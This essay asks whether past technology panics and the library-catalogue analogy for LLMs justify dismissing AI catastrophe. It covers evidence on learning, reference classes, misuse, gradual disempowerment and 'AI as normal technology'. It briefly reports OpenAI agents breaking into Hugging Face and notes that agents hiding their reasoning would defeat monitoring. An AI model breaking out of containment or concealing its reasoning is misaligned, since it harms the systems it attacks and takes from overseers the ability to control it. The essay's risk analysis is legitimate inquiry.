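The July break-in alarmed people, as writing, print and television once did. Many who think of an LLM as a kind of library regard the present fears as a repeat of an old mistake, and LeCun's remark about limiting the printing press relies on that history. The hosts of *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from the Washington think tank ITIF, also relied on it when they spoke of "generations of fear mongers" blaming society's ills on everything from books and bicycles to email.

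The argument is that people feared each new information technology and turned out to be wrong, so people who fear AI are probably wrong too. It works only if the old fears were wrong and AI is enough like the old technologies for their history to apply.

### Writing and memory

Accounts of these alarms usually start with Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from about 370 BC. Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory. In the translation at the Perseus Digital Library, Thamus replies that people who trust writing will stop exercising their memories, and that pupils who read without a teacher will gain "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom". Socrates adds that a written text can't answer questions, and that it reaches readers who have no business with it.

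Nobody tested Greek memories before and after writing spread. The nearest modern evidence compares people who can read with people who can't. *Schooling, Local Knowledge and Working Memory*, a study of three hunter-gatherer societies, reports that readers generally recall word lists and stories better, although in those societies literacy had a weaker link with memory than schooling or numeracy did. *The association between multilingualism and cognitive function*, a study of older people in India with very little schooling, found that those who couldn't read did worse on every mental ability tested. The study cautions that poverty might explain part of the gap.

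These results count against Thamus, but they come from tests that literate people designed. Oral cultures do better at memorizing, which he cared about. *A Review about Functional Illiteracy* notes that they preserve their traditional songs by rote. He was probably right that people who could write things down would learn less by heart.

He seems to have been wrong that this would leave them less wise. The philosopher Hatab (2007) argues in *Writing Knowledge in the Soul* that Greek philosophy would have been impossible without literacy, because a fixed text lets readers go back over an argument and look for inconsistencies. He thinks Plato was defending the trained mind of a literate person and objecting to texts that circulate among readers who can't use them well, not dismissing writing. That would make Plato's alarm partly a complaint about teaching.

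### Monks, cataloguers and the press

In 1492 Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, finished a treatise in praise of copying books by hand. He favoured vellum, made from animal skin, and thought a paper book would last two hundred years at most. History of Information's *Trithemius Favors Vellum over Paper for Long Term Information Storage* points out that he published the treatise as a printed book in 1494 and used printing to expand his abbey's library. A copy in the Bavarian State Library has outlasted his estimate by more than three centuries. Trithemius is a poor example of panic about printing. Brann's *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing* explains that he thought hand-copying better in many respects but regarded the press, on balance, as divinely inspired.

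In 1545 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner complained of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books" and called on kings, princes and the learned to deal with it. In 1685 Adrien Baillet warned that the daily growth in books might return Europe to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome. The historian Blair quotes both in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*.

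Baillet was wrong to fear barbarism, but Gessner's complaint about the abundance of books was justified. He made it in the preface to his own remedy, a catalogue of every known book in Latin, Greek and Hebrew. McMahon observes on a blog about the history of ideas that the catalogue was so large that it added to the problem and needed a separate book of subject indexes.

Scholars had complained of too many books since antiquity, and by the thirteenth century they were making alphabetical indexes. Blair (2011), in *Too Much to Know*, says that print spread this sense of excess to far more people and so created a market for reference books. Library catalogues, now the standard example of a harmless technology, therefore owe something to people who took such an alarm seriously and built a tool to deal with it.

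### The harm that print did

Around 1486 the friar Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, or "Hammer of Witches", a manual on what witches did and how courts should question and convict them. Historians estimate that European courts executed some 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft over the next three centuries. Trithemius and Gessner are not known for worrying about witch-hunting manuals.

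*Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (2024), by the sociologists Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Xiao, compares the dates of the manual's editions with the dates of witch trials in 553 Central European cities between 1400 and 1679. Trials became more likely after an edition appeared nearby, and also after neighbouring cities began holding them. This is good evidence that the book contributed to the trials, but the worst persecution came between about 1560 and 1630, several generations after the first edition. The economists Leeson and Russ, in *Witch Trials* (2018), put more weight on competition between Catholic and Protestant churches, which tried to win followers by showing that they could protect people from witches.

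Print had a part in that competition too. In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Cities with presses tended to be richer and better connected, which could also explain the difference. Rubin tried to account for this by using each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked, because presses spread from there for reasons that had little to do with religion. The wars that followed the split in the church killed millions, although religion was not the princes' only reason to fight.

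At least one person foresaw the religious trouble print would bring. In the mid-1480s the archbishop of Mainz ordered the censorship of books translated into German because he feared what ordinary readers would make of sacred texts. By his own standards, events proved him right within forty years. Few people today would endorse his remedy, and most would value the spread of literacy and science, but the fear of print had some basis. Farrell and colleagues write that earlier cultural and social technologies "all provoked justified concerns" about such things as misinformation and shifts of power. They add that people inside and outside the trades concerned worked for a long time to build the institutions that limited the damage.

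### Google and memory

In 2008 the writer Nicholas Carr asked in *The Atlantic* whether Google was making people stupid. He found he could no longer read a long book without his attention drifting, and he suspected that years of searching and skimming had changed how he thought. Carr retold the story of Thamus, conceded that he might be worrying too much, and said that long-term experiments had yet to settle the matter.

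Three years later, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner's *Google Effects on Memory* (2011) reported the best-known experiments. In one, people answered hard trivia questions and then named the colours in which various words appeared. They were slower when the words related to computers, as if the questions had made them think of looking up the answers. In another, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more than those who believed it would save them. In a third, people remembered which folder held a statement better than the statement itself.

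These results haven't all held up. In 2018 Camerer and a large team repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including the one with coloured words, whose effect they did not find. Hesselmann (2020) also failed to reproduce it. Neither study tested the other results. Schooler and Storm (2021) repeated the experiment about saving and erasing, and found that people did remember less of what they had saved, provided they had reason to trust the computer to keep it. Gong and Yang's (2024) meta-analysis of the published research linked heavy searching to weaker memory for what people had looked up, and the link was smaller for people who already knew more. Where the original studies only compared heavy searchers with light ones, the meta-analysis can't show whether searching weakens memory or people with weaker memory search more.

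Carr's complaint was about reading, and the evidence on that is a little stronger. In *Don't throw away your printed books* (2018), Delgado and colleagues combined 54 studies with more than 170,000 participants and found that people understood texts slightly better on paper than on screens. So search engines probably changed what people bother to remember, much as writing had, and screens may make people read a little less carefully. These effects fall far short of making people stupid, but they do give Carr's worry some basis.

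### Chatbots and learning

Thamus's warning about pupils who only seem wise is easier to test on chatbots, because researchers can take the chatbot away. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), ran such a test with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. After a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, students practised with only their books and notes, with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version. Teachers helped write the tutoring version's instructions, which included the correct solutions and told it to give hints instead of answers. All the students then sat an exam without help.

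| Group | Practice problems, compared with books and notes | Exam without help, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often asked for the answer, which was wrong about half the time, and didn't notice that they had learned less. The tutor removed most of the harm, but students who used it did no better in the exam than their classmates, despite doing far better in practice. Both versions ran on GPT-4, and a current model would make fewer mistakes in school mathematics. That might improve the explanations or make copying the answers more tempting.

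Another trial had much better results. Kestin and colleagues, in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), taught 194 Harvard physics students some topics in class and others at home with an AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. Its designers had given it worked solutions and told it to go one step at a time. The students also attended a selective university, and the researchers tested them immediately after each lesson.

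Two papers compared chatbots with search engines. Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven studies with more than 10,000 participants, some of whom researched how to plant a vegetable garden. People who used an LLM gained shallower knowledge than people who followed links from a web search, and they wrote shorter, less original advice for others. This happened even when both groups had seen the same facts, so the effort of putting an answer together seems to matter. In Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. In the first session, 15 of the 18 who used ChatGPT couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The groups were small and the paper is a preprint, but the gap is large.

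On present evidence, the old worry is reasonable when a chatbot does the student's work, but much weaker when the chatbot is designed to teach. Most of these studies lasted hours or weeks, so they don't show how such tools affect someone who grows up with them.

### Why the alarms repeat

The psychologist Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, offers an account of why each generation seems to have the same argument about new technology. One of her examples is Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and who compared them with chronic alcoholics. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940. Today many parents would be glad to see a child listen to a radio play instead of using a phone.

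Orben divides the cycle into four stages. A new technology spreads, and people connect it with a trend that already worries them, such as youth crime. Politicians take up the cause, which makes them look protective and demands little of them, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how such technologies affect people, so they start over with the crudest question, whether the new device harms all children. They gradually work towards better questions, about which children are affected, what content they see and why they use the technology. Before they can finish, another technology arrives and attention shifts to it.

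Orben says that evidence never calmed the public in any of these cases. Attention shifted from radio to comics to television to video games to social media. People often cite this history as proof that the alarms were false, but it shows only that people stopped worrying, not that anyone refuted the worry. Radio now seems quaint mainly because people got used to it. In the case of comics, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham's claims about delinquency helped to bring in restrictions in the 1950s, and aggression among teenagers remained a problem.

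Orben also doubts that policymakers can learn much from the past, because it is often too different from the future to show what a new technology will do. She discusses the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are clear, society has adapted to it and controlling it has become slow and expensive. Responding to every alarm with "wait and see" therefore means missing the period when control is least expensive. But Orben also criticizes the precautionary principle, under which a maker must first show that a product is harmless, as an extreme solution that could block useful technologies.

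### Testing the induction

The historical argument gets something right. People made nearly the same complaints about radio, comics and smartphones, which suggests that they were partly reacting to novelty. If people raise the alarm whether or not a technology is dangerous, their alarm is not evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety either. The history of panics is therefore a good reason to disregard how frightened people are about AI and to look at what the systems do.

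Suppose someone insists on counting cases anyway. A standard formula, which Laplace devised for predicting from a short record, assumes at the start that every underlying rate is equally likely. If *k* of *n* earlier alarms came true, it gives

$$P(\text{next alarm comes true})=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

If none of the seven alarms about writing, print, novels, radio, comics, television and search engines came true, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/9, or about 11%, that an eighth will. If the archbishop's fear about print counts as having come true, the probability doubles to 22%. Seven cases are too few to justify confidence, and the way they were chosen may make the estimates less reliable.

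The past alarms that appear on lists of mistaken fears were mostly chosen because they are amusing. A writer who wants to show that alarms are silly includes the fear of novels and leaves out the fear of leaded petrol. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and other public-health experts warned that putting lead in petrol would poison the public, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Warnings that people act on can also look foolish later, because the harm never arrives. No such list could include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it.

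The alarms on the list also concerned a different danger, that a technology would change its readers or listeners, usually children, who would then behave badly. Orben cites the observation that critics in such panics tend to think themselves immune. People who fear AI agents mostly expect to be harmed along with everyone else, and they expect the software itself to do the harm. In the same passage, Plato's Socrates says that a text under attack has "no power to protect or help itself" and needs its author to come to its aid, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without OpenAI's help.

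The seven earlier cases give a reasonable forecast of what chatbots will do to memory and schoolwork, where they closely resemble the current one. People will probably lose some habits and gain others, and much will depend on how teachers respond. The cases are nearly useless for judging fears about software that acts, because none of them involved a technology that could act.

### Which class AI belongs in

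The last point is an example of what philosophers call the reference-class problem, which arises whenever somebody predicts one case from the record of a group. The logician John Venn described it in the nineteenth century. Suppose nine out of ten English people are worse off for living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis are better off. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, and the figures alone don't determine which one he should use to decide whether to go.

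AI belongs to an unusual number of groups. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, collected 55 analogies for it and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what it does to the world. They include a brain, a demon, a parrot, a judge, electricity and a pollutant. None of the 55 entries is a library, though the blurry JPEG and the comparison with markets and bureaucracies are both there. For each one, he lists what it draws officials' attention to. Four of them correspond roughly to the classes that matter most here:

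| AI as | What it draws attention to, on Maas's list | What the class's history suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | Communication, income distribution, shifts of power | Large social effects, some of them deadly, through what readers did |
| General enabling technology, like electricity | Use in every industry, changes in inequality | Slow economic change, with accidents that rules made rarer |
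| Weapon | Proliferation, tracing who used it, terrorism | Treaties and controls, with some near misses |
| Agent | Response to goals and incentives, harmful interactions among agents | Very little; the nearest cases are animals and people |

No earlier machine belongs to the last class, so any precedent is a loose comparison. One is the cane toad, which Australian scientists released in 1935 to eat the beetles in sugar cane. The toads left most of the beetles alone, spread across the north of the country, and poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them. An AI agent differs from a toad in most ways that matter, including that it doesn't breed by itself. But both, unlike a library, do things that the people who released them didn't choose.

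How people classify AI affects decisions as well as forecasts. Maas gives the example of Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. If courts treat chatbots as a kind of search engine, the companies may get some of that protection when a chatbot says something false about a person, but they may have to pay damages if courts decide that a chatbot creates its own content. Maas also warns against exaggerating the effect of word choice. In a 2011 study, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing more than those who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups chose policing.

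Maas doubts that a metaphor can be "wrong", rather than more or less suitable for some purpose. That is fair for a judge, who has to extend an old law to a new case and may find several ways to do it. But events can prove a forecaster wrong.

Treating AI as a mind carries risks too. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell examined such metaphors in a 2024 essay in *Science*. According to the education researcher Neil Selwyn's summary in NEPC's *AI … Minding Our Language*, she worries that people who picture software as thinking will trust it with work that needs a person, such as counselling. She also thinks the picture encourages debates about robots' moral rights and lets people read too much into a program's exam results. Her warning applies to people who worship chatbots as well as those who dread them. In February 2026, the podcast *Many Minds* interviewed her in a conversation that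 covered seven common metaphors for AI, namely the parrot, the blurry JPEG, the role player, the crowd, the cultural technology, the alien intelligence and the mirror, of which only the alien suggests something with aims of its own.

By Bartha's test, the record of libraries carries over only to AI systems that also wait for a reader to act. A forecaster who still can't decide may divide her confidence between classes. Suppose she is 90% sure that AI belongs with libraries, where she puts the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, and 10% sure that it belongs with new agents, where she puts it at 20%. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any others:

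$$0.9\times0.001+0.1\times0.2=0.0209$$

Her overall estimate is about 2%, and nearly all of it comes from the class she thinks is less likely. A more accurate figure for agents would therefore change the estimate far more than another century of harmless libraries would.

The Windows on Theory blog post *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) expresses suspicion of any article claiming that AI will certainly cause something because it is "just like" something else, whether the printing press or the atom bomb. Its author still uses metaphors in teaching and research to prompt intuition.

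## What the comparison can establish about existential risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who use the library comparison to dismiss that risk from AI rarely write out the whole argument, but it seems to go like this:

1. Today's LLMs are like library catalogues.
2. A library catalogue could not threaten humanity.
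3. So today's LLMs could not threaten humanity.
4. So fear of an AI catastrophe is misplaced.

Shalizi's feral catalogue post comes closest to making the whole argument. Farrell and colleagues defend the claim about today's LLMs but leave room for debate about hypothetical future systems that are more like agents. They also say that talk of superintelligence "actively distracts" from the problems LLMs already cause, which could be true even if the risk were real.

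### Where the word "AI" changes its meaning

| Claim | What it is about | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are like catalogues | A trained model with nothing attached | Tests of what models can do, and study of their inner workings |
| Catalogues can't threaten humanity | Cabinets of cards | History, which nobody disputes |
| LLMs can't threaten humanity | Whatever people build out of a model | Evidence that LLM products share the feature that makes catalogues safe |
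| Fear of AI catastrophe is misplaced | All AI, including systems nobody has built yet | Forecasts of what developers will build and how well people will control it |

Books have helped to kill people, as the witch-hunting manual did, but no catalogue has come near to ending humanity. Catalogues are safe because they don't act. A bare model doesn't act either, but companies connect models to programs that run commands. The comparison therefore can't show that the resulting products are safe, even though the model alone is harmless.

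A defender could repair the argument by using "LLM" to mean only the bare model. The conclusion would then be that a model can't threaten humanity as long as nobody connects it to anything. That claim is much easier to defend, but few people were worried about unconnected models.

Even a model that only talks can gain influence over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that such a system becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its own answers affect how quickly this happens. A check at launch may show that no single answer can do much harm, but the harm an answer can do will change. Suppose the gardener checks nine in ten of a chatbot's suggestions in her first month and one in ten after a year. The share she takes on trust has risen from 10% to 90%, although nobody has altered the model. Readers also come to trust a good catalogue,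 but its cards don't change in response to what readers say.

The argument's last step, from today's LLMs to all AI, would fail even if the earlier steps were sound. Propeller aircraft can't reach the Moon, but that never meant no vehicle could. Whether the comparison counts against a particular fear depends on how the catastrophe is supposed to happen.

### Losing control of capable systems

The catalogue comparison is most relevant to the fear that AI systems will pursue something people don't want and that people won't be able to stop them. This would require systems that can act, keep pursuing an aim when people oppose them, and obtain whatever they need to continue. A catalogue can do none of this, so if AI systems were like catalogues in these respects, nobody would need to worry about losing control of them.

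AI systems aren't passive like libraries, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But those agents kept changing their aims, so they are weak evidence that software can hold one aim for months against determined opposition. Because the analogy fails, it can't be a reason for confidence that people will keep control of AI systems. Showing that people will lose control would require evidence about how persistent these systems are, what they aim at, and how well the people in charge can contain them.

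"Loss of control" can also mean something less dramatic than a machine revolt. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three ways, drawn from Bales (2024), that AI could disempower people. It could dominate them by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Only domination clearly seems to need software with aims. Software without aims could incapacitate or disenfranchise people who relied on it heavily enough.

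### Helping people who want to do harm

Someone who wants to release a deadly virus supplies the goal himself. He needs software that gives correct advice or does some of the work, whether or not it is an agent in any philosophical sense. The harmlessness of catalogues is therefore irrelevant to this risk. The right comparison is between what he can do with an AI system and what he could do without one, which the uplift trials measure.

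The Persuasion essay *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls the fear that machines will rise up and wipe out humanity unsupported by any realistic understanding of the technology, but concedes that people could use AI to design highly contagious and deadly viruses. It replies that the same risk exists without AI, and that the same AI systems could help develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even a universal one.

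Both replies have some force, but neither settles the matter. A risk that exists without AI can still grow with it. Designing vaccines faster helps only if factories can produce the doses and people get them in time, whereas the attacker chooses when to start. The balance might still favour defenders, but that depends on facts about biology and public health that a comparison with libraries can't establish.

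An attack could also kill many people and still fall far short of causing extinction. The trials of mid-2025 models give some reassurance about novices, since hardly any completed the core laboratory tasks with or without LLMs. They provide much less evidence about what a well-funded team of experts could do with newer models, which is probably the case that matters most for existential risk.

### Ceasing to be needed

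Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which no AI system tries to seize power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people at least some of what they want, partly because people apply deliberate pressure by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems have never been able to run without human work and thought.

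In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People can buy things because someone pays them to do useful work. If firms come to pay for AI instead of workers, most people lose their main source of money, and with it their influence over what the economy produces.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and people willing to obey the law, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend the vote. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Harmful ideologies have also had a natural limit, because an ideology that ruins its followers eventually has too few left to spread it. That limit may disappear if software can spread it instead.

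This could happen without anyone intending it. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. People who see that AI will soon do a job stop training for it, which increases the need for AI to do it. Governments could protect human work, but the companies that profit from replacing it will have growing wealth with which to influence governments. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to do so.

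They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. The first could lead to the second. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while people's share of its income falls to a tenth of what it was. People are then twice as rich as before (20 × 0.1). But if land rents rise in step with the whole economy, their income will rent only a tenth as much land as it used to (2 ÷ 20). They could have cheap entertainment and medicine and still struggle to afford somewhere to live or grow food.

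Kulveit and colleagues count even the comfortable version as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent, because people could no longer direct resources towards what they value. Anyone who doubts that a rich, idle humanity belongs in the same category as an extinct one will be less worried by this argument, unless they think the absolute version is likely.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent or event. Replying that an LLM has no goals therefore doesn't address the risk, just as the power loom's lack of malice didn't protect weavers' livelihoods.

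### Older monsters, and what kept them in check

Farrell and Shalizi's comparison of LLMs with markets and bureaucracies is much closer to this worry than the card catalogue is. They offered it in an *Economist* essay, *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), as a correction to people who expected a rebellion. In the extended version, *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) writes that machine-learning systems won't rise up and overturn us "any more (or any less) than markets, bureaucracy and democracy have already".

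The words in brackets make the sentence less comforting. Farrell points out that Friedrich Hayek, who admired markets, accepted that they are incapable of justice and that people are at the mercy of systems no individual can understand. Shalizi's own note on the essay, *On Shoggothim* (2023), calls LLMs recent and still minor members of this family of monsters.

People have lived with markets and bureaucracies for centuries, often well, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this shows they can live with AI too. In Programmable Mutter, Farrell quotes the *Economist* essay's description of markets and states as unliving systems that "run on human beings". A market needs customers with money, and a ministry needs clerks, who can refuse an order or tell a newspaper about it. Deposit insurance and libel law came from sustained effort by people these systems needed. If AI did the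 work, markets and states would lose the dependence on people that has helped to keep them tolerable. By Bartha's test, this is a critical difference between the precedent and the case of AI.

Farrell and Shalizi argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI can't replace bureaucracy wholesale, because officials choose between aims that no formula can rank. They were responding to enthusiasts for AI government, but their argument also answers Kulveit and colleagues. In 2023 Farrell thought LLMs would probably transform older systems rather than replace them. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, organisations will go on needing people, and the process Kulveit and colleagues describe should slow or stop.

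The labour share stayed steady through the introduction of the loom, the tractor and the computer, which supports their view. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the sums, but a person still had to know which sums to do, and AI might learn to do both. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Much of the disagreement is about whether future AI systems will be able to do nearly all human work.

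Dependence could cause trouble well before that. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use LLMs, suggests that workers will compete with people who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If people using assistants are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing it.

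People may also become too dependent on a system to switch it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but have no workable alternative if they stop it. A hospital would be in this position if its staff no longer knew how to schedule operations by hand. The paper doesn't treat this as inevitable, and recommends independent fallback systems, people who keep the old skills, and rehearsed procedures for changing over.

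### Doubts that don't depend on libraries

Someone can reject the catalogue comparison and still think that AI catastrophe is unlikely. The best-known argument of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society, rather than a separate species. They regard it as a tool that people can and should control.

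Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a new ability in a laboratory is only the start of a long process. A company has to turn the model into a product, and people have to learn to use it. Organisations and laws then have to change, which often requires many parties to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

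This is also their answer to people who expect AI to improve itself until it becomes superintelligent. They expect self-improvement to fall short of superintelligence because better software design can't remove obstacles outside the software. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement.

Alignment means giving a system the aims its developers intend, while control means limiting what it can do, whatever its aims are. Narayanan and Kapoor think control without alignment is possible, needs no scientific breakthrough and isn't particularly hard. They say a reader can reject this argument about safety and still accept what they write about the economy.

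The July break-in counts against the claim that control isn't hard, since OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its agents and failed. But OpenAI also missed several warnings, which suggests that more careful work would have helped. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) offers what it calls a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. It says the safety community has largely seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment, which that community expects to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. If agents learn to hide their reasoning, control will become harder too, because one way to catch a misbehaving agent is to read its written reasoning.

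Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander replied that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. They answered that he had misread them, because they count the tools people use as part of human ability and claim that well-trained teams with simple software already forecast nearly as well as possible. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, oliviahelens disputes both predictions and suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people, the writer included, would like it to be true.

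The evidence on persuasion has moved somewhat against them, since AI beat both the debaters and the canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, so the prediction could still be right if "against their own interests" is read fairly narrowly.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about speed, a slow change can be large. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that their essay seems to expect AI to become able to replace people in much of what they do over the next few decades, and that "normal" is the wrong word for this. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a change without sudden jumps, though they expect the pressure to replace people to begin soon. Slow diffusion helps a lot by giving people time to notice a problem and respond, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.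 Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the period they describe.

In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats and the end of human labour "valid things to worry about" and says he is glad that people research them. His position is more modest than the conclusion of the catalogue argument, and he supports it with evidence about AI and the institutions that use it.

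### Putting numbers on the doubt

The forecaster who divided her confidence between libraries and new agents can treat the whole argument in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is 80% sure that AI is relevantly like a catalogue. She puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Writing *c* for her confidence in the analogy, her overall estimate is

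$$c\,r_{\text{holds}}+(1-c)\,r_{\text{fails}}=0.8\times0.001+0.2\times0.1=0.0208$$

That is a total of about 2.1%, of which 2 percentage points come from the case in which the analogy fails. Halving the risk in that case would nearly halve the total, whereas doubling the 0.1% risk in the case where the analogy holds would barely change it. To get the total down to 0.2% without changing either risk, she would have to be about 99% sure of the analogy, and few analogies deserve that much confidence.

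Other people would put in other numbers:

| Who is estimating (all numbers invented) | Confidence in the analogy | Risk if it holds | Risk if it fails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster above | 80% | 0.1% | 10% | 2.1% |
| Someone surer of the analogy | 95% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Someone who expects control to work | 80% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Someone who fears gradual disempowerment | 80% | 5% | 10% | 6% |

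In the last row, most of the risk comes from the case in which the analogy holds. Someone who fears dependence thinks even a passive technology can end badly, so they would reject 0.1% as too low for a catalogue-like AI. The same is true to a lesser extent of someone who fears misuse. The usual conclusion, that the estimate depends mostly on the case where the analogy fails, assumes that machines with goals are the only danger.

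A sceptic could object that "the analogy fails" includes harmless cases, such as LLMs turning out to be original mathematicians that never take an action. If only one in ten of the ways it could fail involves dangerous systems, and the rest carry no risk, the estimated risk given failure drops from 10% to 1%, and the total risk to about 0.3%.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that "not unreasonable". It argues that the real mistake is letting the industry set the terms of the debate, whichever number it gives. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, written during the same controversy, says that nobody has any idea how to build machines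 too capable for people to control. If he is right, 10% is far too high for the near future.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such figures should guide policy at all. In *At a glance*, they list a July 2024 essay whose title calls AI existential risk probabilities too unreliable to inform policy, and whose subtitle speaks of laundering speculation through "pseudo-quantification". Nobody can check the 10% against a record of past cases, and multiplying one guess by another doesn't produce a measurement. Using the 2.1% to set a budget would be the mistake they describe.

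Even without numbers, anyone who decides that no precautions are needed has judged the risk to be small, usually relying on some view of what happens if the reassuring comparison is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that, because the parts of a worldview support one another, their own view is more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong, if it is wrong at all. Someone who takes both sides seriously should therefore be wary of settling on a mild future halfway between them, which neither side expects. She would do better to ask what precautions she would want if either side were right, starting with those that would be a small burden if the sceptics are correct, such as rehearsing how to run a hospital without its AI.
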